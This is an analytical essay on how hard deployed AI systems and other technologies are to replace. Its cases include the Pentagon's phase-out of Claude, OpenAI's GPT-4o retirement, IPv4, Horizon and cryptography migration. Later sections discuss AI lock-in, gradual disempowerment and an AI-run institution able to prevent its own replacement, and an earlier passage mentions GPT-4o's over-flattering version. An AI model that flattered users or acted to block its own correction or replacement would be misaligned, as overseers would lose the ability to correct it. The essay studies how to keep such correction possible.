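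The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Defense Department and some other agencies up to six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day. That night, OpenAI's chief executive announced an agreement to put its models on the classified network, according to CBS News' *Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

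A memo of 6 March gave instructions for carrying out the order. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that commanders had 180 days, until 2 September, to remove the technology. Contractors had to stop using Anthropic's products in their defence work by the same deadline. Only the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. Applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

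The memo gave priority to systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026). Contractors also had to certify that they had complied. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected many requests for exemptions, partly because contractors might struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

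A source close to Palantir, the defence-software company that hosted Claude on the classified networks, told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. Changing what people had built around Claude was harder. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and identifies possible targets, used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported in March that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven.

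Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that they considered Claude better than the alternatives. One contractor said the department's career IT staff "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Developers complained that they would lose agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. Some staff went back to Microsoft Excel for searches Claude had done, while others delayed the change because they were still using Claude to build new workflows.

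The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. The bet was reasonable, because a team with six months to make a two-month move can wait four months and still finish on time, and it avoids the work altogether if the order is withdrawn while it waits.

The courts gave people more reason to wait. A California court issued an injunction against the designation in late March, according to *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026). The legal position on defence work became clearer only on 25 September, when a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026). Most of the department had already moved by then.

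On 10 September, eight days after the memo's deadline, Michael estimated that the transition was about 90% complete and predicted that it would finish by the end of the month. In early October, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The removal therefore took a little over seven months, about a month longer than the memo allowed.

Michael didn't say what the 90% measured. If the estimate was accurate, the department had been moving about 14% of its use each month. At that rate, the last 10% would take about three weeks, which is close to the time it actually took. The final systems therefore don't seem to have been unusually hard to change.

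The whole removal was faster than one forecast suggested. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, had told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. That forecast may not have applied to Maven, which stayed in place while its models changed. The Pentagon also had an agreement with OpenAI from the first night, so it didn't have to find a willing supplier first.

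### Two accounts of Maven

Officials and anonymous sources gave different impressions of how smoothly the change went. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". A month later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations. The Pentagon was by then using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026).

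Several sources described a slower withdrawal to the BBC, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*. They said that the department had still been using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence the week before its October statement, and that Claude had also supported operations against Iran. One said that staff had used Anthropic's tools, including its Mythos models, throughout the dispute. The sources also said that Claude was part of Maven, where it and other language models helped to identify potential targets.

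Both accounts could be true, because TVN24 doesn't give a date for Claude's last use in Maven. Claude may have left Maven by early summer and remained in other classified systems until the autumn. But Kahn told the BBC that Claude's deep integration with Maven had made it difficult to remove quickly, which is harder to reconcile with an early and easy removal.

Michael and Sankar both had reasons to present the change as easy. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar credits the freedom to switch models with driving Palantir's commercial growth. The BBC's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't judge their motives. The two sides' accounts of the delay don't conflict, since Michael acknowledged that about a tenth of the work remained after the deadline.

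It is even less clear whether the replacements were as good. Michael said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. In the spring, a contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models may have improved between the two statements, and neither man offered test results.

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, it was becoming more dependent on Maven, the platform around it. On 9 March, three days after the memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg announced in a letter that Maven would become a "program of record", which gives it stable, long-term funding. *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (The News International) reports that the Pentagon awarded Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in 2024 and raised the limit to $1.3 billion in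 May 2025. By September 2026, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the department's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

The Pentagon can now choose among several companies' models, and Maven probably made this easier, since Palantir could change models for all its users in one place. But if the Pentagon had to drop Palantir itself, it would need to replace the software that connects its data, users and models, and it would have fewer old systems to fall back on.

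### OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI could remove a model from its own product without anyone's approval. On 7 August 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option.

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), two researchers read 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. About 13% mentioned depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% expressed emotional attachment to it. These figures include the 6% that did both.

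One person who used GPT-4o in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Another had named the model Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". A user who feels that way can't solve the problem by exporting their chat history to another company's model. Lai found few posts about moving to another service and suggests that many users saw the companion as inseparable from OpenAI's service.

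Some people objected mainly to losing the choice. Demands about rights or consent appeared in 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of the others. The figure was 52% among posts that used words such as "forced", but only 31 posts did. Lai treats these as associations, and people who already think in terms of rights may be more likely to write "forced".

The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who use a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical users. The study is good evidence that some people had both practical and emotional reasons to stay, but it can't show how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users did. Wu's later, larger study covers 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and also finds that people valued their long-term relationship with the model and doubted that its replacement was adequate. It has the same bias, because Wu searched for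 the same hashtag.

Attachment to a model can make a fault harder to correct if the fault is part of why people like the model. OpenAI had already rolled back an over-flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. According to Wu, it later listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o in a discussion of ChatGPT's safety. Some of the warmth that users wanted back may have been what OpenAI was trying to reduce. That would not explain the whole protest, since people also complained that GPT-5 was less creative and less reliable for their work.

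OpenAI had more success with the second removal. On 29 January 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some paying subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's style. It said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and given users more control over their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

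If that 0.1% applied to the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in spring 2025, it would still mean 500,000 people. It may also understate demand among users who could choose GPT-4o. If only one user in twenty had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. These users also had to select an older model instead of accepting the default, and from September 2025 OpenAI could switch sensitive conversations to another model whatever they had selected.

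Even so, use had fallen far enough for OpenAI to go ahead with the withdrawal despite renewed protests. Some people may have come to like the newer models, while others may have stopped bothering to change the default, and the 0.1% figure doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

The February removal applied only to ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew one version from its API four days later, but Wu reports that developers could still use a November 2024 version there, which was older than the version ChatGPT users had known.

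### Comparing the two removals

| | Claude at the Pentagon | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who could decide | The customer, although its supplier objected | The supplier, although some customers objected |
| Substitutes | No other such model on classified networks at first, then several companies' models | GPT-5 immediately, as well as other companies' chatbots |
| Time to complete | A little over seven months from the order | A little over six months from the first removal |
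| Who bore the costs | Staff and contractors who changed their work, and Anthropic, which lost defence business | Users who had adapted to the model or become attached to it, and OpenAI, which kept it running for six more months |

The two removals took about the same amount of time, but for different reasons. OpenAI could have kept GPT-4o off ChatGPT in August, but restored it because customers objected. The Pentagon's leaders were willing to act at once, but were delayed by approvals, the need to rebuild workflows and reluctant staff. A supplier that hosts a model can therefore withdraw it faster than a large customer can stop depending on it, provided the supplier is willing to upset people.

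In both cases, the people who decided to withdraw the model avoided much of the disruption. Pentagon leaders didn't have to redo their searches in Excel, and OpenAI's managers didn't have to rebuild a customer's creative business. Decision-makers in this position can withdraw a model too hastily as well as too slowly. The six months OpenAI allowed after August gave users time to adapt and the company time to improve the substitutes.

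OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers partly because it risked losing them to competitors, and the same risk could make it restore a model with a serious fault. The Pentagon could also have given in to its staff, but Hegseth had publicly called the decision final. Neither removal followed the discovery of a dangerous fault, so neither shows how people would have reacted to evidence that the model was doing harm.

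The cases are also poor tests of what happens when agents run whole operations. Kahn described Claude's use at the Pentagon in March as closer to a chatbot than to an agent acting freely. It ran on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places, and it couldn't fire a weapon. Reuters found that some developers had built agents to search data, but people could still do at least some of that work by hand.

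The Pentagon's unclassified AI service, GenAI.mil, was limited too. One official told Vincent in September that they couldn't build agents with it or connect it to their inbox, although in July the Navy had photographed sailors being taught to build agents. GPT-4o's users mostly had conversations with it. They could ask another model their next question, even if they disliked its answer.

An agent that runs an accounts department has work in progress when someone switches it off. It may have approved 300 invoices that it hasn't yet paid, promised one vendor an early payment and asked another to correct a bill. A replacement without a record of this could pay twice or break the promise. If the clerks have left, the company can't keep paying its vendors by hand while it works out what the old agent had agreed to.

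## When a deployed system becomes too entrenched to correct

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude. Engineers have spent thirty years replacing the internet's address system and are roughly halfway through. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why people tend to find out late that a system has become entrenched.

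### Collingridge's dilemma

People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that manufacturers could easily have changed the car's design in 1908, but nobody could have predicted its effect on the air. Now everyone can see the effect, but so many other technologies have developed around the car that changing it means changing them too.

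Early warnings about a technology don't always lead to its correction, because officials may listen to an expert whose conclusions are more convenient. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and public-health scientists warned about it within a few years. The United States banned it for road vehicles only in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it to motorists, stopped in 2021. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe how the findings of one man, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, resulted in a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

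Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was insurmountable. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it at little expense. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend without some idea of the mistakes to come. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could say how much to spend on the ability to reduce it. Croy more modestly advises developers to make sure that at least some of the options they pursue are easy to correct.

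Experience since 1980 suggests that Collingridge was too gloomy about regulation. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of managing such risks, finds that the dilemma is real but manageable. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, a new kind of factory still emits smoke, which regulators know how to measure. Regulators usually act late, after millions of polluting cars are on the road, but they often catch up. The article cites estimates that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after tighter controls.

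According to the article, regulators have more trouble with new causes of harm, with harms that depend on how people react, and with technologies that are diffuse and hard to define. AI agents present both familiar and unfamiliar problems. Accountants know how to look for a bill paid twice, but they have little experience of looking for the same mistake in a thousand companies at once.

### Technological momentum

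The historian Thomas Hughes gave another account of why old systems resist change. In *Networks of Power* (1983), a comparison of the growth of electricity supply in the United States, Britain and Germany, he described large, mature systems as having momentum. These systems include machines as well as the companies, government agencies, professional societies and schools around them, where people have skills and careers that suit the existing design. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) reports that Hughes thought it took something like a war to disrupt this momentum.

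London's electricity supply early in the twentieth century shows that law, as much as machinery, can make a system hard to correct. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, counts 65 utilities in greater London, with 49 types of supply system and ten different frequencies, so a Londoner might make toast with one kind of electricity and light an office with another. Chicago had a single, cheaper system. British engineers were just as capable, but laws passed by Parliament since 1882 had kept electricity supply within the boundaries of local governments, many of them medieval in origin. Parliament began to undo this in 1926, when it created a board that went on to build a national grid by the mid-1930s.

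Momentum is better at describing resistance to change than at predicting it. If people say a system has momentum only after it has resisted change, the word doesn't explain why it resisted. Sovacool and colleagues add that mature systems do get rearranged, challenged and eventually abandoned, as happened to American electric trams and British coal. *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a mid-1980s interview in American Heritage, reports that Hughes believed society can tame technology, as apprehensive English councils did when they held up electrification for years.

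Collingridge used the term "hedging circle" for one way a system can create the need for itself. Genus and Stirling explain it with electricity. Planners forecast that demand will grow, so they build power stations just in case. Consumers then get used to plentiful power, and demand grows as forecast. Similarly, a company that expects an agent to handle all its invoices may stop training clerks, and after a few years it has to rely on the agent because nobody else can do the work.

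### Why everyone may stay when everyone would rather leave

Even users who dislike a system may not leave it. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether an industry could get stuck with a standard when a better one was available. It could not if all the firms wanted the same thing and knew it. Suppose ten firms decide in turn whether to adopt a new invoice format, and all would gain if all changed. The tenth firm will change if the other nine have. The ninth knows this, so it will change if the first eight have. The same reasoning applies back to the first firm, which changes because it knows the rest will follow.

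The reasoning fails when firms aren't sure what the others want. Suppose two trading partners would each gain $10,000 if both changed formats, but a firm that changed alone would lose $30,000. A firm should go first only if it is more than 75% sure that its partner will follow. If each is 70% sure, both wait, and both miss the $10,000. The problem gets worse with more partners. If a firm needs all ten of its partners to follow, being 97% sure of each isn't enough, because the chance that all ten follow is only 74% (0.97¹⁰).

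Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. In the two-firm example, a phone call would probably fix it, since neither firm has a reason to lie about wanting to change. Talking helps less when firms disagree. A firm that prefers the old format can announce that it won't switch, which deters its partners from switching even though it would eventually have followed them. Many industries also have someone who can break the deadlock, such as a supermarket chain that can tell its vendors which format it will accept from January.

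### A threshold for correction

If the harm from a fault and the cost of replacing the agent both grow in proportion to the number of users, that number doesn't affect whether replacement is worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault costs each user $50 a year and people will go on using the agent for another four years. Correcting the fault would save $200 per user, so if replacing the agent costs $100 per user, replacement is worthwhile whether the agent has a thousand users or a hundred million.

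A large user base makes correction uneconomic only if the cost per user rises with adoption. This could happen because more systems have to change together, because experts are scarce, or because users have forgotten how to work without the agent. The cost per user can also fall. If a supplier can repair a hosted agent for $10 million, the repair costs $10 per user with a million users and 10 cents per user with a hundred million.

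Now suppose that replacing the agent costs $40 per user, plus another $2 per user for every million users it has. At 80 million users, the cost reaches $200 per user (40 + 2 × 80), which equals the savings from replacement. An agent that starts with 5 million users and doubles them every six months reaches 80 million in two years.

| Months since launch | Users | Replacement cost per user | Total cost | Total harm avoided |
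|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 million | $50 | $0.25 billion | $1 billion |
| 12 | 20 million | $80 | $1.6 billion | $4 billion |
| 18 | 40 million | $120 | $4.8 billion | $8 billion |
| 24 | 80 million | $200 | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| 30 | 160 million | $360 | $57.6 billion | $32 billion |

Whether replacing the system is worthwhile therefore depends on when somebody finds the fault. Replacement at 18 months saves $3.2 billion more than it costs, but by 24 months the net saving is zero. If engineers need six months to prepare the replacement while people keep signing up, the deadline for finding the fault is 18 months.

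When the number of users grows quickly, the severity of the fault has little effect on the deadline for replacing the agent. If the harm were $100 a year instead of $50, the limit would rise from 80 million users to 180 million, but the agent would reach it only seven months later. If users doubled every year instead of every six months, the deadline would come two years later. If the market stopped growing at 60 million users, replacing the agent would always be worthwhile. Past the limit, restricting the agent or closing it to new users may still be worthwhile.

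As with the agent that wrongly withheld vendors' payments, a fault can also persist because whoever decides whether to fix it doesn't bear the harm. Suppose the supplier pays for the replacement but bears only $30 of the $200 harm to each user, through refunds and cancelled subscriptions. It won't replace the agent, however many users there are, because replacement costs at least $40 per user. If it bore half the harm, it would replace the agent only while there were no more than 30 million users, a number the agent passes in the sixteenth month.

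Croy's objection applies here too, because in the first month nobody knows that the harm is $50 a year or that the cost will rise by $2 per million users. The calculation is more useful for sorting past cases than for setting a date in advance.

### IPv4: a shortage that everyone saw coming

Every device on the internet needs an address to send and receive data. The format in general use since 1983, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, which is fewer than one per person. Engineers realised in the early 1990s that these would run out, and in December 1995 they published a replacement, IPv6, which allows far more addresses. The central reserve of IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011. By Google's measurements, fewer than 1% of its users connected through IPv6 at the start of 2012, and close to half did by 2025.

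Engineers saw the problem and had a solution when only about 16 million people were online, so the move from IPv4 to IPv6 isn't a case of Collingridge's dilemma. The move was difficult because IPv4 and IPv6 devices can't communicate directly. A network that moved early still had to keep IPv4 to reach everybody else, so it paid for two systems and gained little. Farrell and Saloner's model fits this only in part, because network operators could hardly doubt that most of the others were waiting too.

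The harm also stayed small. Engineers found a way for many devices to share one address, so all the phones and laptops in a house can use a single connection. Since February 2024, Amazon's cloud service has charged half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address, or about $44 a year. Many companies would rather pay that than rebuild a network. By the test above, some of the delay was sensible.

The internet's predecessor, the ARPANET, made a similar change almost overnight on 1 January 1983, when it replaced its old protocol with the one that includes IPv4. The network connected only a few hundred computers, and the US Defense Department, which ran it, could cut off any that didn't comply. By 1995 the internet was thousands of times larger and nobody had that power. The larger size and the lack of central control both made a change harder, but we can't tell from this one comparison how much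 each contributed.

Newcomers adopted IPv6 faster. The Indian mobile operator Jio, which launched in 2016 with few old systems to support, relied heavily on it from the start.

### Horizon: a fault that others paid for

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office, began to appear in branches in 1999. Self-employed people called subpostmasters ran many of the branches and had to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed. Bugs in the software sometimes made Horizon show a shortfall when no money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

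Subpostmasters noticed errors in the Post Office's Horizon accounting system almost at once, but many who called the helpline were told that nobody else had the problem. Fujitsu held the technical records that could have proved them right. From 2000, English criminal courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Computer Weekly magazine published seven subpostmasters' stories in 2009. In 2019, in a case brought by hundreds of subpostmasters, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 had not been remotely robust. Parliament quashed most of the subpostmasters' remaining convictions in 2024.

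For most of that time, a false shortfall of £10,000 cost the Post Office nothing, because the subpostmaster had to pay it. The Post Office could have stopped prosecuting people on Horizon's evidence at any time without changing the software.

The Post Office began work on its own replacement for Horizon, but by 2024 the estimated cost had reportedly risen from £180 million to £1.1 billion. Branches were still using Horizon 25 years after its introduction. By mid-2025, compensation to subpostmasters had passed £1 billion, and taxpayers were paying most of it. If the Post Office had expected in 2005 to pay this itself, it would have had a strong reason to investigate.

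### Cryptography: replacing a lock while people are using it

Websites, banks and software companies rely on the same few mathematical methods to keep data secret and prove who sent it. These methods form a monoculture, and specialists have long dealt with weaknesses in them.

A weakness is easiest to deal with when it is found before anyone depends on the system. In 2022, two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for a new encryption standard, in about an hour on one processor core. Hardly anyone had deployed it, so its designers could simply tell people not to use it.

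SHA-1 took much longer to replace. It turns a file into a short fingerprint, and no two files should have the same one. Chinese researchers showed in 2005 that two files with the same fingerprint would be easier to find than people had thought, and a team from Google and a Dutch research institute found a pair in February 2017. By then the main web browsers had largely stopped accepting websites' security certificates based on SHA-1. A few browser makers could force the change because a website that ignored them would lose its visitors. SHA-1 remained in use elsewhere, and the US standards agency, NIST, wants it gone by the end of 2030, 25 years after the first warning.

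A larger replacement is now under way because a powerful enough quantum computer could break the methods that most of the internet uses to agree on secret keys and sign data. NIST published its first standards designed to resist such attacks in August 2024, and a 2022 US presidential memorandum set 2035 as the target for reducing most of the risk. Late correction is unusually harmful here, because an attacker can record encrypted data today and read it once the old method fails. Under a rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca, a hospital that must keep records secret for 20 years and needs five years to change its encryption has to start 25 years before anyone can break the old method.

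On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but they saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the weaknesses don't affect the new US standards. Both companies brought forward their move to those standards to the first half of 2027. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the National Security Agency had told the most sensitive US networks on 2 December to "immediately accelerate" their move.

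These decisions fit the threshold well. The expected harm rose, so changes that had seemed worth making by 2035 became worth making within months. It helped enormously that the replacement already existed. But the two companies have only set a new date, not finished migrating, and they control their own servers, whereas nobody can update every old card reader, factory controller and car. The web will probably move first. By late 2025, about half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large network company, already used quantum-resistant key exchange. Reaching that share took about two years, compared with thirty for IPv6, because browser makers could turn it on for their users and a browser could fall back to the old method if a website didn't support the new one.

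### "Cannot" and "will not"

People describe all of these systems as impossible to change, but they mean different things by it.

| What needed to change | Who could order it | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| IPv4 addresses | Nobody, for the whole internet | Little gain for a network that moved early, and a cheap workaround |
| Prosecutions based on Horizon | The Post Office | It didn't bear the losses and denied the fault |
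| Horizon's software | The Post Office | The cost and difficulty of building a replacement |
| Weak cryptography on the web | Browser makers and large hosting companies | Little, once they agreed on a date |
| Weak cryptography in old devices | Thousands of separate manufacturers and owners | Equipment that nobody can update |

One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine a single decision-maker who could order the change and would bear all the harm. Under such a decision-maker, the Post Office would have stopped its prosecutions within weeks. A single owner of the internet might still have kept IPv4 for years, because sharing addresses was cheaper. The owner of a million old card readers would still have to buy new ones. Claude could be removed from the Pentagon, and GPT-4o from ChatGPT, as soon as someone with authority insisted.

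Outsiders should be careful about accepting a supplier's claim that a change is impossible. During its antitrust trial, Microsoft maintained that it couldn't remove Internet Explorer from Windows without damaging Windows. The computer scientist Edward Felten wrote a program that removed the ability to browse the web with Internet Explorer, and Judge Jackson accepted that Windows still worked. Some of what looks like entrenchment in an agent platform may likewise be a choice that suits the supplier.

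### Warning signs

Collingridge looked for features that could show a technology would be hard to correct, even if nobody yet knew what was wrong with it. He identified four from cases such as tower blocks, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. Genus and Stirling list them as long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. AI data centres have all four. The models that run in them have fewer, since a company can often replace one model with another without new construction.

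For agents, the cases above suggest some other things that a regulator or a large customer could check:

- A law, contract or court rule names the product or presumes that it works.
- Nobody has tried doing the work without the agent in the past year.
- The supplier can't list the outside systems that depend on it.
- The date for retiring an old version has slipped more than once.
- People who report a fault hear that they are the only ones, and have no way to compare notes.
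- Whoever could order a replacement doesn't pay for the agent's mistakes.
- Engineers spend more each year on workarounds and less on a replacement.

Horizon would have shown several of these signs by 2005. This is weak evidence for the list, because the list is partly based on Horizon and nobody has checked how often systems with the same signs turn out to be easy to replace. The list leaves out the number of users because a hosted agent with 200 million users and one well-rehearsed way to switch it off could be easier to correct than a program that runs in 500 hospitals and that nobody has ever tried to remove.

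### From an entrenched product to permanent institutions

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in detail that AI could make institutions or values last far longer than IPv4 has. By AGI they mean, roughly, AI that can do human work at least as well as people can. By lock-in they mean that some feature of civilisation becomes almost certain to persist, a much stronger condition than a customer's dependence on a supplier.

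Past regimes ended because rulers died, successors had other ideas, subjects rebelled or neighbours invaded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove each of these causes. An institution run by AI systems could store its goals digitally and consult an unaltered copy of the original system whenever it was unclear how the goals applied. Its staff wouldn't age and could watch for rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

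Arithmetic supports the claim about storage. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its goals, each with a 1% chance of corruption every year, and repairs them annually by majority vote. A majority would be corrupted in the same year about once in 100,000 years, or about once in 30 million billion years with 21 copies. But this assumes that the copies fail independently. Copies of one AI system would share its flaws, so an institution could preserve the text of its goals perfectly and still misread it in the same way every time.

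William MacAskill argues more broadly in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the effects of present choices may not fade over the centuries, contrary to a common view. Several developments could make them last, including AI-enforced institutions, rulers who live indefinitely, and settlements in space that are easier to defend than to attack. His argument would still hold if one of these turned out to be impossible, but they aren't fully independent, since most rely on very advanced AI.

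A popular agent platform is a long way from permanently locking in people's values. IPv4 has been entrenched for decades without locking in what people say online or whom they elect. To lock in values, a product would have to keep the same ones from each version to the next, and versions can be short-lived. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default after little more than a year. The system, or a group that controlled it, would also need the power to prevent its own replacement. It would have to survive every later war, disaster and invention, and either reach every country or overpower the rest, because any country with a different system would remain as an example and a rival.

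The timescales are very different too. If a system has a 1% chance of falling each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. An even chance of lasting a million years requires an annual risk of about 1 in 1.4 million. Thirty years of slow progress with IPv6 is almost no evidence about a risk that small. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman could reply that the risk needn't stay constant, because an institution that has eliminated its rivals is safer than before. That is fair, but it assumes that AI systems will reliably pursue the goals people give them, which developers can't yet guarantee.

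In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to lock-in that needs no founding agreement. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the result as an effectively irreversible drift in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems come to outperform human experts in each.

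This argument is the most relevant to agent platforms, because ordinary adoption could drive the process it describes. A company that hands its invoices to an agent takes a very small step in that direction. The argument holds only if AI replaces most human work and the people who lose influence fail to stop the process while they still can.

Jedlička doubts that they would fail. Jedlička argues that in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Real societies organise against changes they dislike, and countries adopt technologies at different speeds. English councils, for example, delayed the spread of electricity despite its usefulness. A gradual decline could therefore stall, reverse or turn into open conflict well before AI had taken over.

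The objection is strong against the claim that the drift is inevitable. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because conflict can end badly and Jedlička's own list of social forces includes lock-in. Opposition also depends on leverage. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would remove that need. If they are right, people would have to resist before AI had replaced most of them, when they might not yet see a reason to.

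## Measures that keep replacement possible, and what they cost

Collingridge recommended decisions that are cheap to reverse, and Croy replied that keeping them reversible also costs money. A company that uses agents can at least estimate some of those costs.

### A second supplier in working use

The surest way to find out whether another supplier's agent can do a job is to give it some of the work. A company might send 90% of its invoices to its main agent and 10% to a rival's. The company then has working sign-ins and tested instructions for the rival's agent, and clerks who know how it behaves, none of which it would get from a signed but unused contract.

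If the second agent costs $60,000 a year and cuts the cost of a full switch from $400,000 to $150,000, it pays for itself as long as the company switches at least once every four years or so. This estimate leaves out the bargaining power the company gains if its main supplier raises prices.

Using two suppliers protects a company better against outages than against mistakes, because the suppliers' services seldom fail at the same time but their models may make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes also take longer to notice than outages.

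Some companies try not to depend on AI suppliers for the parts that are hardest to replace. According to IT Brew, the drug company Sanofi put its data in a central store and built its own AI system, Concierge, which it hopes will handle 80% of its IT support requests within two years. Sanofi built both with the data company Snowflake and a start-up that Snowflake backs, so it may just have become dependent on different suppliers. The sales-software company 6sense minimises its use of fine-tuned models, embeddings and instructions tailored to one model's quirks. This makes its agents easier to move but may make them less accurate.

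### Rehearsals and manual work

Rehearsing a replacement can reveal undocumented dependencies. A company could run a replacement agent on last month's invoices without paying them, then let it handle real ones for a week. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, recommends a test export before scheduling a move, because it can show which files, permissions, connections or logs need separate attention.

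Netflix provides some evidence that rehearsals work. It had been deliberately switching off its own servers for years when Amazon had to restart part of its cloud in September 2014. The restart affected 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 main database servers, and 22 failed to restart, but Netflix reported no downtime. But replacing a server with an identical one is much easier than replacing an agent, and a rehearsal soon goes out of date if either supplier changes its model.

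Being able to work manually helps when no agent is available or when nobody trusts the agents' answers. In March 2019, attackers locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. Many of its plants kept working with paper and manual controls, and some retired workers came back to help. A firm whose last experienced clerk left ten years ago may not have anyone to call back. Even with manual work, the attack cost Norsk Hydro tens of millions of dollars.

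A company can keep fewer clerks than it would need to replace the agent completely. If it receives 500 invoices a day and a clerk can process 60, it would need nine clerks to handle them all. Two could handle the most urgent 120, such as tax bills and payments to vendors who would otherwise stop deliveries. They would have to process some invoices by hand every week to stay in practice.

### Staged updates

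Staged releases, like those CrowdStrike introduced after its 2024 outage, limit the damage only if somebody notices the fault before the update reaches everyone. Suppose a platform handles a million invoices a day and an update makes the agent misread one in 10,000. If the supplier sent the update to 1% of customers first, those customers would together see about one extra error a day, which they would probably take for an ordinary mistake.

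Staged rollout also delays fixes. If a supplier takes a week to send out a security fix, attackers can study it and spend that week exploiting the flaw against customers who haven't received it. Suppliers therefore need a faster schedule for urgent fixes, although a rushed fix can be faulty.

### Rights to switch and to take data away

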